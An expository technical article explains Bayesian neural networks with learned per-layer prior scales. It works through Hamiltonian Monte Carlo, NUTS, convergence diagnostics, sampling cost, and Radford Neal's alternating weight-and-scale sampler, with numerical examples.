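# Bayesian neural networks with learned prior scales: posterior inference and the cost of sampling

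## Learned prior scales, predictive uncertainty and the cost of one sample

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single trained value for each. The prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem updates the prior to a posterior distribution, which shifts probability toward weights that explain the data better. Predictions average over the posterior. Where many functions fit the data, the networks in the posterior disagree, and the spread of their outputs measures the prediction's uncertainty.

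The prior on each weight is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Its standard deviation, the prior scale σ, sets how large the weight can reasonably be. Few people have any intuition for the right σ in a given layer of a given network. One way around this is to give σ a prior of its own (a hyperprior) and infer it from the data along with the weights. Radford Neal built networks of this kind in the 1990s. In a later review, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2011), he remarked that how efficiently a sampler draws the scales can often determine the efficiency of the whole computation.

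### A small network and its posterior

Take a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and a single output:

$$f(x; w) = W_2 \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ holds 200 weights and $W_2$ holds 20, and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ add 21 more, so $w$ stands for 241 numbers. For a regression problem, suppose each observed value is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the data $D$ given the weights, is then

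$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\, f(x_i; w),\, s^2\big).$$

A classifier differs only in that the network gives one score per class and the likelihood is the probability of the correct labels. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-layer classifier of this kind as a test problem for samplers.

For the prior, let every weight be an independent draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes this as the standard choice for basic architectures, favoured for its mathematical convenience. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

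$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any particular $w$. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is an integral over all 241 weights and has no closed form. Evaluating it on a grid is infeasible, because ten points per weight would give $10^{241}$ points. The marginal likelihood can also be used to compare prior scales.

To predict $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, one averages the likelihood over the posterior. With $S$ posterior draws $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(S)}$ in hand, the average becomes a sum:

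$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w^{(k)})$$

This is the predictive distribution. Its quality is usually measured by the log predictive density, the average log probability it assigns to held-out outcomes, with higher values being better.

Two kinds of uncertainty enter the predictive distribution, and for regression they separate cleanly:

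$$\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = s^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\big[f(x^*; w)\big]$$

The $s^2$ term is the variance of the noise in the data. The other term is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which function the network should compute. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the predictions of the posterior networks have standard deviation of about 0.3 near the training data and 1.2 far from it, then the predictive standard deviation is 0.58 near the data and 1.30 far from it. More observations would shrink the 0.3 and the 1.2, but they would only improve the estimate of the noise, not reduce the noise itself. A network trained in the ordinary way can estimate $s$, but it lacks the epistemic term because a single set of weights has no spread.

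### A fixed scale is weight decay

Take the negative logarithm of the posterior, with σ held fixed:

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j w_j^2 + \text{const}$$

The first term is the usual training loss, summed over examples. The second is weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that practitioners add to keep a network from overfitting, and its coefficient is exactly $1/(2\sigma^2)$. A scale of 1 means a coefficient of 0.5. A scale of 0.1 means 50, so a prior ten times narrower is a penalty a hundred times stronger. (Most training software averages the loss over examples instead of summing, which divides the coefficient by $N$. With 1,000 examples and σ = 1 it comes to 0.0005, a number that will look more familiar.)

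Training with weight decay amounts to choosing a Gaussian prior over the weights and finding the peak of the resulting posterior. A Bayesian neural network uses the same objective but also keeps the other plausible networks. Both approaches require choosing the prior scale σ, usually by trying several values and comparing them on validation data, which becomes tedious when each layer has its own σ.

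### Making the scale unknown

Give each layer $l$ its own scale $\sigma_l$, and give each scale a hyperprior $p(\sigma_l)$. The prior on weights given scales, together with the hyperprior on the scales, makes a hierarchical prior. Counting each layer's offsets among its weights, the first layer of the example has $n_1 = 220$ of them and the second has $n_2 = 21$. The joint density of everything in the model is

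$$p(D, w, \sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \; \prod_{l=1}^{2} \left[ p(\sigma_l) \prod_{j=1}^{n_l} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_l} \exp\!\left(-\frac{w_{lj}^2}{2\sigma_l^2}\right) \right].$$

The posterior over weights and scales is proportional to this expression, now with 243 unknowns. The factors $1/\sigma_l$ in front of the exponentials contribute $-n_l \log \sigma_l$ to the log posterior. The weight-decay formula could drop this term because it is constant when the scale is fixed. When the scale is learned, dropping the term would mean that raising $\sigma_l$ always reduced the penalty, and the scales would grow without bound. If the term is kept and the hyperprior is ignored, the best $\sigma_l^2$ for a given set of weights is their mean square.

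A concrete hyperprior shows what this buys. Let $\sigma^2$ follow an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 2, whose density is proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-3} \exp(-2/\sigma^2)$. Its mean is 2. Integrating σ² out of the prior for one weight gives

$$p(w) = \int_0^\infty \mathcal{N}(w; 0, \sigma^2)\, p(\sigma^2)\, d\sigma^2 = \frac{3}{8}\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{4}\right)^{-5/2},$$

which is a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It looks roughly Gaussian in the middle and has much heavier tails, so a few large weights come as less of a surprise.

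Each weight on its own has a heavy-tailed prior, which one could write down directly without the hierarchy. The hierarchy also makes the weights in a layer dependent, because they share σ². Given the value $w$ of one weight in the layer, σ² still has an inverse-gamma distribution, now with shape 2.5, scale $2 + w^2/2$ and mean $(2 + w^2/2)/1.5$. A weight of 3 raises the expected σ² for the rest of the layer from 2 to 4.33, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 1.33. The expectation stays at 2 if $w^2 = 2$, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.41 in absolute value. The probability that another weight in the layer exceeds 3 in absolute value is 4% before any weight is known, 12% after a weight of 3 and 2% after a weight of 0.

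In a real network nobody reveals a weight. The data constrain some of the weights, through the likelihood, and those constraints reach the rest of the layer through σ. For $n$ weights the expected σ² given all of them is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2 \mid w] = \frac{4 + \sum_j w_j^2}{n + 2},$$

so the hyperprior counts for as much as two extra weights whose squares are both 2. In a large layer that is next to nothing. If the weights in both layers of the example had a mean square of 0.25, the expected σ² would be 0.27 for the 220 weights of the first layer and 0.40 for the 21 of the second.

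The inverse-gamma prior is popular largely because, given the weights, each variance has a distribution of standard form that a program can draw from exactly. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014) handles the variances this way. Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023), in *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, use a prior close to the one in the worked example. They put the same distribution on one scale per layer and then multiply the weights by a further 0.1, which gives a typical weight a size of about 0.1. They included the layer scale because it made their fitting procedure more stable. In a related prior, they describe the corresponding quantity as a weight-decay hyperparameter for the layer, as the algebra above suggests.

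Other versions differ in how many weights share a scale and in how heavy the prior's tails are. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) compares one scale for the whole network, separate scales for the weights and offsets of each layer, and a finer division in which the first hidden layer alone has 13 scales. Its hyperprior on the precision $1/\sigma^2$ is a Gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Integrating out the scale as before gives a single weight a Student-t prior with 2 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. For later layers, the second parameter is one over the number of units in the preceding layer, because a unit sums the signals from all of those units and the sum would otherwise grow with the layer's width. This argument goes back to Neal. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) also uses Student-t distributions, but to approximate the posterior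 of a layer's weights.

### Drawing from the posterior

The posterior has no closed form, so the standard approach is to sample from it with a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. One designs the transition rule so that the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution, which means that if the current state is a draw from the posterior, so is the next. If a suitable chain runs for long enough, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

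Random-walk Metropolis is the simplest such rule. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the current weights and computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new point to the density at the old one. It moves to the new point with probability equal to that ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise it stays at the current point and counts it again. The unknown $p(D)$ appears in both densities and cancels. A random direction in 241 dimensions is almost always a bad one, so large proposals are rejected and the chain moves slowly through the small ones that are accepted.

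Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the random walk with directed motion. Physicists introduced it in 1987 to simulate quantum chromodynamics, and its use in statistics began with Neal's neural networks. The vector $q$ contains all the unknowns: the weights and, when the scales are free, the logarithms $\log \sigma_l$, which can take any real value. (Changing variables from $\sigma_l$ to $\log \sigma_l$ adds $\log \sigma_l$ to the log density.) The potential energy $U(q)$ is minus the log posterior, up to a constant. Neal pictures a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is $U$. The puck speeds up as it descends towards probable weights and has enough momentum to climb out the other side. One iteration goes as follows.

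1. **Draw a momentum.** For each unknown, draw a fresh value $p$ from a standard Gaussian. The total energy is $H = U(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum p^2$.

2. **Simulate the motion.** Take $L$ leapfrog steps of size ε, each consisting of half a step for the momentum, a full step for the position and another half step for the momentum:

$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(q), \qquad q \leftarrow q + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(q)$$

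3. **Accept or reject.** Move to the end point with probability $\min\big(1, \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})\big)$. Otherwise stay at the starting point and count it again.

Exact motion would conserve $H$, and every proposal would be accepted. The leapfrog steps are approximate, and the third step corrects for their error. The correction works for any step size because leapfrog motion is exactly reversible and exactly preserves volume. Numerical error therefore affects the acceptance rate but not the stationary distribution (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026, in the survey *Sampling the Funnel*). The fresh momentum in the first step is also necessary, because without it $H$ would stay nearly constant and the chain could never reach weights whose $U$ exceeds the starting value of $H$.

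Each leapfrog step needs one new gradient of $U$, since the second momentum half step of one update and the first of the next use the same gradient. For a neural network, computing this gradient takes one forward and backward pass over the whole training set. One such gradient evaluation is the natural unit for measuring the computation used in sampling.

The number of steps a trajectory needs depends on the shape of the posterior. Neal illustrates this with a two-dimensional Gaussian that has unit standard deviations and a correlation of 0.95. It forms a thin ellipse, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 along its short axis and 1.40 along its long axis. With ε = 0.25 the simulation is stable, and after 25 steps the error in $H$ is 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. At a step size of 0.45, twice the smaller standard deviation, the energy grows without bound. The narrowest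 direction therefore limits the step size and the widest determines how far the trajectory has to travel, so the number of gradients per useful move grows with the ratio of the two widths. In a slightly thinner ellipse (correlation 0.98), Neal compared HMC using 20 leapfrog steps of 0.18 with 20 random-walk updates of the same size. HMC rejected 9% of its proposals and crossed the ellipse in systematic sweeps, while the random walk rejected 37% and explored much less of the ellipse.

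### NUTS

HMC leaves the user to choose ε and $L$. With too few steps it becomes a random walk again, and with too many the trajectory curls back on itself and wastes gradients. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced NUTS, which removes the need to choose $L$. NUTS extends the trajectory both forwards and backwards in time, doubling its length each time, until the two ends begin to approach each other. It then picks a state from the trajectory in a way that keeps the posterior stationary. A warm-up phase tunes ε to reach a target acceptance rate. Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian models, runs on a version of NUTS with a cautious default target of 0.8. *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025) credits Stan's well-engineered version with making HMC arguably the default algorithm for general-purpose Bayesian work. The drawback of NUTS is that the number of gradients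 per draw is not known in advance.

### How much a chain is worth

Successive draws resemble one another, so a thousand draws from a chain carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between draws $k$ iterations apart, for some quantity of interest. For $n$ draws the effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k}.$$

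Fearnhead and colleagues derive the effective sample size (ESS) by computing the variance of a chain's average and asking how many independent draws would give the same variance. If the autocorrelation starts at 0.9 and decays geometrically, the autocorrelations sum to 9 and the denominator is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, so 2,000 draws are worth about 105 independent ones. The sampling error in a posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS, or about a tenth of a standard deviation here. That is usually accurate enough for an average prediction, but tail probabilities need a larger ESS.

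Effective sample size is defined separately for each quantity estimated from a chain. The prediction at one input may mix quickly while a scale σ_l in the same run mixes slowly. A low effective sample size for σ_l is a warning even when the scale itself is not of interest, because the spread of the weights, and therefore the epistemic uncertainty, depends on σ_l.

The formula also presumes that the chain has reached the posterior and explored it. To check, one runs several chains from scattered starting points and compares them. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B/n$ the variance of the chain means, for $M$ chains of $n$ draws. In its basic form the R-hat statistic is

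$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{V}}{W}}, \qquad \hat{V} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)W + \frac{B}{n} + \frac{B}{Mn}.$$

R-hat is near 1 when the chains agree. If four long chains all have variance 1, but one has a mean near 1 and the other three have means near 0, R-hat is about 1.12. The traditional limit was 1.1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using the draws only if an improved version of R-hat, which also detects chains that differ in spread, is below 1.01. The effective sample size must also be large enough.

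R-hat on individual weights can be high even when two chains agree on every prediction, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The 20 hidden units in the example have 20! orderings, and the chains may settle in different ones. For this reason Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call diagnostics on the weights uninformative. They also caution that comparing predictions can make chains look more alike than they are, and they regard a proper convergence check for these networks as an open problem. R-hat is still sensible for the learned scale σ_l, which means the same thing in every chain because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the sum of squares in each layer.

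### The cost of an answer

The total bill for sampling is a product of four factors:

**cost = gradient evaluations per effective draw × cost of one gradient × effective draws per chain × number of chains**

The first factor is the number of leapfrog steps in a run divided by its effective sample size. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida recommend this ratio for comparing samplers because a method cannot improve its score just by taking longer trajectories. If trajectory length and effective sample size both triple, the ratio stays the same. The count should also include gradients computed during warm-up.

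For the small network, suppose a chain of 1,000 draws takes 31 leapfrog steps per draw, and so uses 31,000 gradients. If its effective sample size is 250, each effective draw takes 124 gradients. Four such chains use 124,000 gradients, which takes about two minutes if one pass over the data takes a millisecond. Training the same network by plain gradient descent for 1,000 passes would take one second. Running the chains in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

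The standard objection to sampling has long been that it takes about 100 times as much computation as training. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling, accept that it took 10 or 100 times as much with older methods and software. They cite recent comparisons in which sampling takes about as long as the initial optimisation, once each chain has a good starting point. Each prediction then needs one forward pass per stored draw. They estimate that prediction with current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network, even when the passes run in parallel.

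The first factor also depends on the number of unknowns, $d$. The standard analysis assumes that the target consists of $d$ independent variables and derives this dependence from the acceptance step. Every variable contributes a little to the energy difference between the old point and the new, so the total grows with $d$ unless the step size shrinks. For random-walk Metropolis with step size $\varsigma$, the expected total is proportional to $d\varsigma^2$, so $\varsigma$ must shrink as $d^{-1/2}$. A random walk needs on the order of $1/\varsigma^2$ steps to cover a fixed distance, so the number of steps grows as $d$. For HMC, the leapfrog error is much smaller and the expected total is proportional to $d\varepsilon^4$, so $\varepsilon$ need only shrink as $d^{-1/4}$. Because the motion is directed, the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon$, or $d^{1/4}$. Each step of either method requires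 an amount of arithmetic proportional to $d$.

| Sampler | Step size | Steps per independent draw | Best acceptance rate | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | $d^{-1/2}$ | $d$ | 0.23 | $d^2$ |
| HMC | $d^{-1/4}$ | $d^{1/4}$ | 0.65 | $d^{5/4}$ |

*Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) proves the HMC step-size and acceptance results for independent and identically distributed components. Going from 241 unknowns to 24,100 multiplies the work of random-walk Metropolis by 10,000 and that of HMC by about 316. For HMC, a factor of 100 comes from the larger network and applies to training too, and the remaining factor of 3.2 comes from longer trajectories. In theory, the exponents can be reduced further. The variance of a proposal has to shrink as $1/d$ for random-walk Metropolis and as $1/d^{1/3}$ for MALA, a simple gradient-based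 method. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis, 2026) constructs gradient-based proposals for which the power of $d$ is arbitrarily small.

This analysis assumes a well-behaved target. Neal's derivation uses independent variables, and he says "this is not what any real practical problem is like", though he thinks they are a reasonable model for some. Correlation alone does no harm, because HMC with a rotationally symmetric momentum distribution performs the same when the coordinates are rotated. The analysis also starts from a chain that has already reached the posterior, so it leaves out the time needed to get there. For networks with learned scales, the more damaging assumption is that the target's width in each direction stays the same everywhere. With σ_l = 1, weights that the data hardly constrain can range over a unit or so, and HMC can take steps of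 a comparable size. With σ_l = 0.01, the prior holds the same weights within a few hundredths of zero, and a step much above 0.02 is unstable. A posterior that allows both values of σ_l contains both regions, joined in a funnel, and no single step size suits them both.

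## Radford Neal's networks: alternating between weights and scales

Radford Neal's sampler avoids the step-size conflict by updating weights and scales in separate steps. HMC moves the weights while every scale stays fixed, so the program can choose step sizes that suit the current scales. It then redraws the scales with the weights fixed, which takes one draw per scale from a known distribution. Neal described an early version in a technical report, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992), whose title uses the older name for HMC. On the report's test problem, the method found suitable weight scales automatically. He gave the full treatment in his PhD thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1995), which became a book in 1996. Since 1995 he has also distributed a software package, Flexible Bayesian Modeling (FBM). His seminar talk *MCMC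 Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version he released that April, which can run on graphics processors.

### One round of the sampler

Each round begins with HMC on the weights, as in the previous section, except that the scales are constants. The program then turns to the scales. Suppose $n$ weights share the variance σ², and σ² has an inverse-gamma hyperprior with shape $a$ and scale $b$. The likelihood depends on the weights but not on σ, so it drops out once the weights are known. Only the hyperprior and the Gaussian prior on the weights remain:

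$$p(\sigma^2 \mid w, D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{(\sigma^2)^{-a-1} e^{-b/\sigma^2}}_{\text{hyperprior}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(\sigma^2)^{-n/2} e^{-\sum_j w_j^2 / 2\sigma^2}}_{\text{prior on the weights}}$$

Collecting the powers and the exponents gives

$$\sigma^2 \mid w, D \;\sim\; \text{Inverse-Gamma}\Big(a + \frac{n}{2},\;\; b + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j^2\Big).$$

To draw from this distribution, the program draws $g$ from a gamma distribution with shape $a + n/2$ and rate 1, then divides $b + \tfrac12\sum w_j^2$ by $g$. This step is called Gibbs sampling, which means drawing one unknown from its exact distribution given all the others. It needs a sum of squares and one random number but no gradient evaluation, so nearly all the computing time goes to HMC.

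If the small network of the previous section has $a = b = 2$ and a mean square weight of 0.25 in both layers, the variance for its first layer, which has 220 weights, follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 112 and scale 29.5. With the weights held fixed, successive Gibbs draws of σ would scatter by about 5%. The second layer has only 21 weights, so its distribution has shape 12.5 and scale 4.6, and the draws would scatter by about 15%.

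The noise variance $s^2$ works the same way. With an inverse-gamma prior, its conditional has shape $a + N/2$ and scale $b$ plus half the sum of squared residuals, where $N$ is the number of training cases.

Each of these updates leaves the joint posterior stationary, so alternating them does too.

Neal's second reason for separating the scales is how FBM sets its step sizes. Each weight gets its own, based on a rough estimate of how sharply the log posterior curves in that weight's direction. A weight on an input that takes large values needs a small step, because a slight change in the weight changes the output a lot. For weights deeper in the network, the inputs are the hidden units' values, which depend on the weights below them. Using the actual hidden values to set step sizes would break the sampler, because the step sizes at the end of a trajectory would differ from those at its start.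 A trajectory run backwards would then not retrace its path, and the acceptance rule relies on that reversibility.

FBM instead computes typical hidden values from the current scales, so a weight whose scale is 0.01 gets a step size of that order, and the step size can grow when the scale later grows to 1. This is valid only if the scales stay fixed during the trajectory. Neal adds, without details, that updating the scales inside HMC "causes other problems as well".

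### Which weights share a scale

Neal gives separate scales to the input weights, the output weights and the offsets (biases), because the three control different features of the function. A hidden unit computes $\tanh(ux + a)$ for input $x$, which switches between −1 and 1 around $x = -a/u$, over a distance of about $1/|u|$. The scale of the input weights therefore controls how fast the function can change. In Neal's samples from the prior of a network with 1,000 hidden units, functions with σ = 5 on the input weights are much wigglier than those with σ = 1. The offset scale, relative to the input scale, controls how far from the origin the switches can be. The scale of the output weights controls the function's height. Neal gives these scales hyperpriors that span a few orders of magnitude.

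A finer division gives every input its own scale. Neal calls this automatic relevance determination (ARD). Let $u_{ij}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$:

$$u_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \sim \text{Gamma}\Big(\text{mean } \frac{1}{\sigma_*^2},\ \text{shape } \alpha\Big)$$

The top-level scale $\sigma_*$ sets the typical size of the $\sigma_i$ and has a gamma prior on its own precision, $1/\sigma_*^2$. A gamma prior on a precision is equivalent to an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, so with $H$ hidden units the Gibbs conditional for $\sigma_i^2$ is inverse-gamma with shape $\alpha + H/2$ and scale $\alpha\sigma_*^2 + \tfrac12\sum_j u_{ij}^2$. The conditional for $\sigma_*$ has no such simple form, because $\sigma_*$ enters both as a variance and as a precision, but a general one-dimensional sampler can handle it.

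Relevance determination works through feedback between the HMC updates of the weights and the Gibbs updates of the scales. Large weights on an irrelevant input add variation to the output that is unrelated to the target, which lowers the likelihood, so HMC tends to move those weights towards zero. Their sum of squares is then small, so the next Gibbs update draws a small $\sigma_i$, which holds the weights near zero in the next HMC update. The input stays in the model but has almost no influence.

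How far the scale can fall depends on the shape α. With 20 hidden units and $\sigma_* = 1$, an input whose weights have a root mean square of 1 gets an expected variance of about 1.1. For an input whose weights have a root mean square of 0.05, α = 0.5 gives an expected variance of 0.055, so σ is about 0.23, more than four times their root mean square. With α = 0.05, σ is about 0.09. A larger α keeps the inputs' scales closer together and so switches off fewer inputs.

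### Very wide networks

A learned output scale needs a hyperprior that takes the width of the network into account. With $H$ hidden units the output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the value of hidden unit $j$. Under the prior, the terms in the sum are independent with mean zero, so the sum has variance $H\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$. If $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_v$ is 1, the output has a standard deviation of 3.2 with 20 units and 32 with 2,000 units. Someone who widens the network without changing the prior is in effect predicting much larger outputs.

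Setting $\sigma_v = \omega/\sqrt{H}$ removes the problem. The standard deviation is then $0.71\,\omega$ at any width, and the hyperprior goes on ω. The chapter on priors in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* grew out of a 1994 report about what happens when $H$ goes to infinity under this scaling. The output at one input $x$ is a sum of many small independent terms with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any set of inputs. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance here is

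$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')].$$

Statisticians at the time limited the number of hidden units to avoid overfitting, but a network with properly scaled priors approaches a sensible model as hidden units are added. In his thesis, Neal got good results on small data sets with large networks of this kind, and he concluded that the network's size does not need to match the amount of data.

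The limit also weakens the case for using a network at all. If one can compute $K$, matrix operations on the training set give exact predictions without the weights. In the limit each output weight goes to zero, so no hidden unit matters individually, and different outputs of the same network become independent functions. Neal's answer was a prior with heavier tails. If the output weights have a Cauchy distribution whose width shrinks as $1/H$, the limit still exists, but a few hidden units keep weights of appreciable size and can represent features found in the data. There is no feasible way to compute directly with that limit, so Neal suggested that actual networks might be useful after all.

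Those results hold for fixed scales, and a learned ω changes the limit. All $H$ output weights share the same ω, so the central limit theorem does not average it away as $H$ grows. Given ω, the function is a Gaussian process, and averaging over an inverse-gamma ω² turns the Gaussian into a Student-t distribution, just as it did for a single weight. In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) cite a recent proof that covers the posterior as well as the prior. When the last layer's variance and the noise variance have inverse-gamma distributions, the posterior network converges to a Student-t process. They know of no other earlier result on wide posterior networks that does not assume a fixed prior variance.

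The algebra is short when one variance σ² multiplies both the function's covariance and the noise. Let the $N$ training targets $y$ have covariance $\sigma^2 C$, with $C$ known, and let $Q = y^\top C^{-1} y$. Then

$$\sigma^2 \mid y \;\sim\; \text{Inverse-Gamma}\Big(a + \frac{N}{2},\;\; b + \frac{Q}{2}\Big),$$

which is the Gibbs conditional again, with $N$ observations in the place of $n$ weights. Predictions follow a Student-t distribution with $2a + N$ degrees of freedom. With 50 observations the tails are nearly Gaussian, and what changes is the width. In a Gaussian process with a fixed σ², the predictive variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not at all on the observed targets. With a learned σ², it scales with $(b + Q/2)/(a + N/2 - 1)$. Take $a = b = 2$ and $N = 50$. If the targets are as large as σ² = 1 implies, $Q$ is about 50 and the factor is 1.04. If they are twice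 as large, $Q$ is 200, the factor is 3.9, and the error bars double. A network with σ² fixed at 1 would keep its original error bars in both cases.

Learned scales in earlier layers don't give a formula this simple, because they change the shape of $K$ as well as its size. Apollonio and colleagues study a prior in which each hidden unit has a random variance, shared by its outgoing weights. The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, and the network's outputs remain dependent on each other, which fixes one of the defects of the Gaussian limit.

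### Test problems and computing time

In his thesis, Neal tested these networks on several synthetic and real data sets, including a simulated robot arm, where the network predicts the position of the arm's end from its joint angles, and house prices in the Boston area. According to the abstract, large networks gave good results on small data sets, and the Bayesian approach was effective at determining which inputs were relevant.

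The NIPS 2003 feature-selection challenge was a harder test, with five classification problems that had between 500 and 100,000 inputs. Neal and Jianguo Zhang won it. They first cut the inputs to a few hundred at most, then used Bayesian networks with relevance determination along with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian method for hierarchical clustering. The win is good evidence that the approach predicts well on difficult data, but weaker evidence for learned scales in particular, since the winning entry combined several methods.

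Neal's 2022 talk gives the clearest picture of how much computation sampling takes. One task, from the competition site Kaggle, was to predict whether a molecule produces a certain biological response from 1,776 unexplained features. He trained on 3,000 molecules and kept 751 for validation. Looking at the data, he found that the features fell into six groups with distinct properties, so he gave each group its own first layer of 8 hidden units. Scales within each group let the inputs differ in relevance, and further scales let the groups differ too. With two more hidden layers and an output, the network had 17,457 parameters.

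The run had 4,000 iterations of 2,500 leapfrog steps each, or 10 million gradient evaluations. It took 10 hours on one RTX A4000 graphics card, which is 3.6 milliseconds per gradient. That is practical for a data set of this size if the predictions matter enough to wait overnight.

The other task was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Neal trained a convolutional network with 239,370 parameters on 45,000 of the images. HMC could handle a network of this size. Along a trajectory of 100 steps, the error in the total energy oscillated within a few tenths and did not build up, so most proposals would pass the acceptance test. But the run took 11 days on the same card. Each of the 500 iterations scanned the training images 200 times, for a total of 100,000 scans, while ordinary training of an image network on this data set takes a few hundred. Neal skipped the acceptance step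 for the first 300 iterations to save time, so only the last 200 used the exact sampler.

### Why the scales move slowly

Alternating between weights and scales slows sampling in a way that the time per gradient doesn't measure. Suppose $n = 100$ weights share a scale σ and the data barely constrain them. HMC draws the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so their root mean square differs from σ by chance, typically by $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 7%. The Gibbs step then draws a new σ near that root mean square, again with a scatter of 7%. The two deviations are independent, so one round changes σ by about 10%, up or down with equal probability.

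This is a random walk, so the distance it covers grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. Doubling σ means moving by ln 2 = 0.69 on the log scale, which takes about $(0.69/0.10)^2 \approx 48$ rounds if HMC refreshes the weights completely each time. If the sum of squares keeps half of its chance deviation from one round to the next, the number doubles to about 95. With $n$ weights, σ needs about $n/2$ rounds to double even when HMC refreshes the weights completely. For 10,000 weights that is nearly 5,000 rounds.

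When the data determine the weights closely, the slow walk disappears. The sum of squares and the range of plausible scales then stay about the same from round to round, and a single Gibbs draw can land anywhere in that range.

An exact identity covers everything in between. Two successive draws of a scale are independent given the weights drawn between them, so any correlation between the two must come through those weights. At stationarity, and with complete refreshment of the weights, the correlation between successive values of log σ is therefore

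$$\rho_1 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\log\sigma \mid w)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\log\sigma \mid D)}.$$

The numerator is about $1/(2n)$, the spread of a single Gibbs draw. The denominator is the spread of the whole posterior for log σ. If the correlations decay geometrically, one effective draw of log σ takes $(1+\rho_1)/(1-\rho_1)$ rounds:

| Posterior standard deviation of log σ | Rounds per effective draw, 100 weights | Rounds per effective draw, 10,000 weights |
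|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (σ known to about 10%) | 3 | 400 |
| 0.2 (σ known to about 20%) | 15 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 (σ known to about a factor of 2) | 190 | 20,000 |

With 100 leapfrog steps per round, each effective draw of σ takes, in the worst case, about 19,000 gradient evaluations for 100 weights and 2 million for 10,000 weights.

Wide networks have this problem. The number of output weights grows with $H$, so each Gibbs draw of the output scale comes from a narrower distribution. The posterior for that scale does not narrow in the same way, because $N$ observations cannot determine log ω more precisely than to within $1/\sqrt{2N}$. With 100 observations and 2,000 hidden units, the ratio in the identity is at most 100/2,000, and an effective draw takes at least 39 rounds. The $1/\sqrt{H}$ scaling keeps the model sensible as the network grows but does not speed up the sampler.

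The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 run. Cutting 100,000 scans into trajectories of 100 steps would give 1,000 rounds, enough for less than one effective draw of a scale shared by 10,000 weights and known to within 20%. The predictions may still be good, but for such a layer the sampler would behave much as if the scale were fixed at whatever value it reached early in the run.

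A scale that moves slowly is also easy to miss, because over a few hundred rounds its trace stays within a narrow band and may look settled. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida similarly warn that in hierarchical models generally, a chain that never enters the region of small scales can still look well mixed in its trace plots, which hides the resulting bias. Running several chains from very different starting scales would expose the problem.

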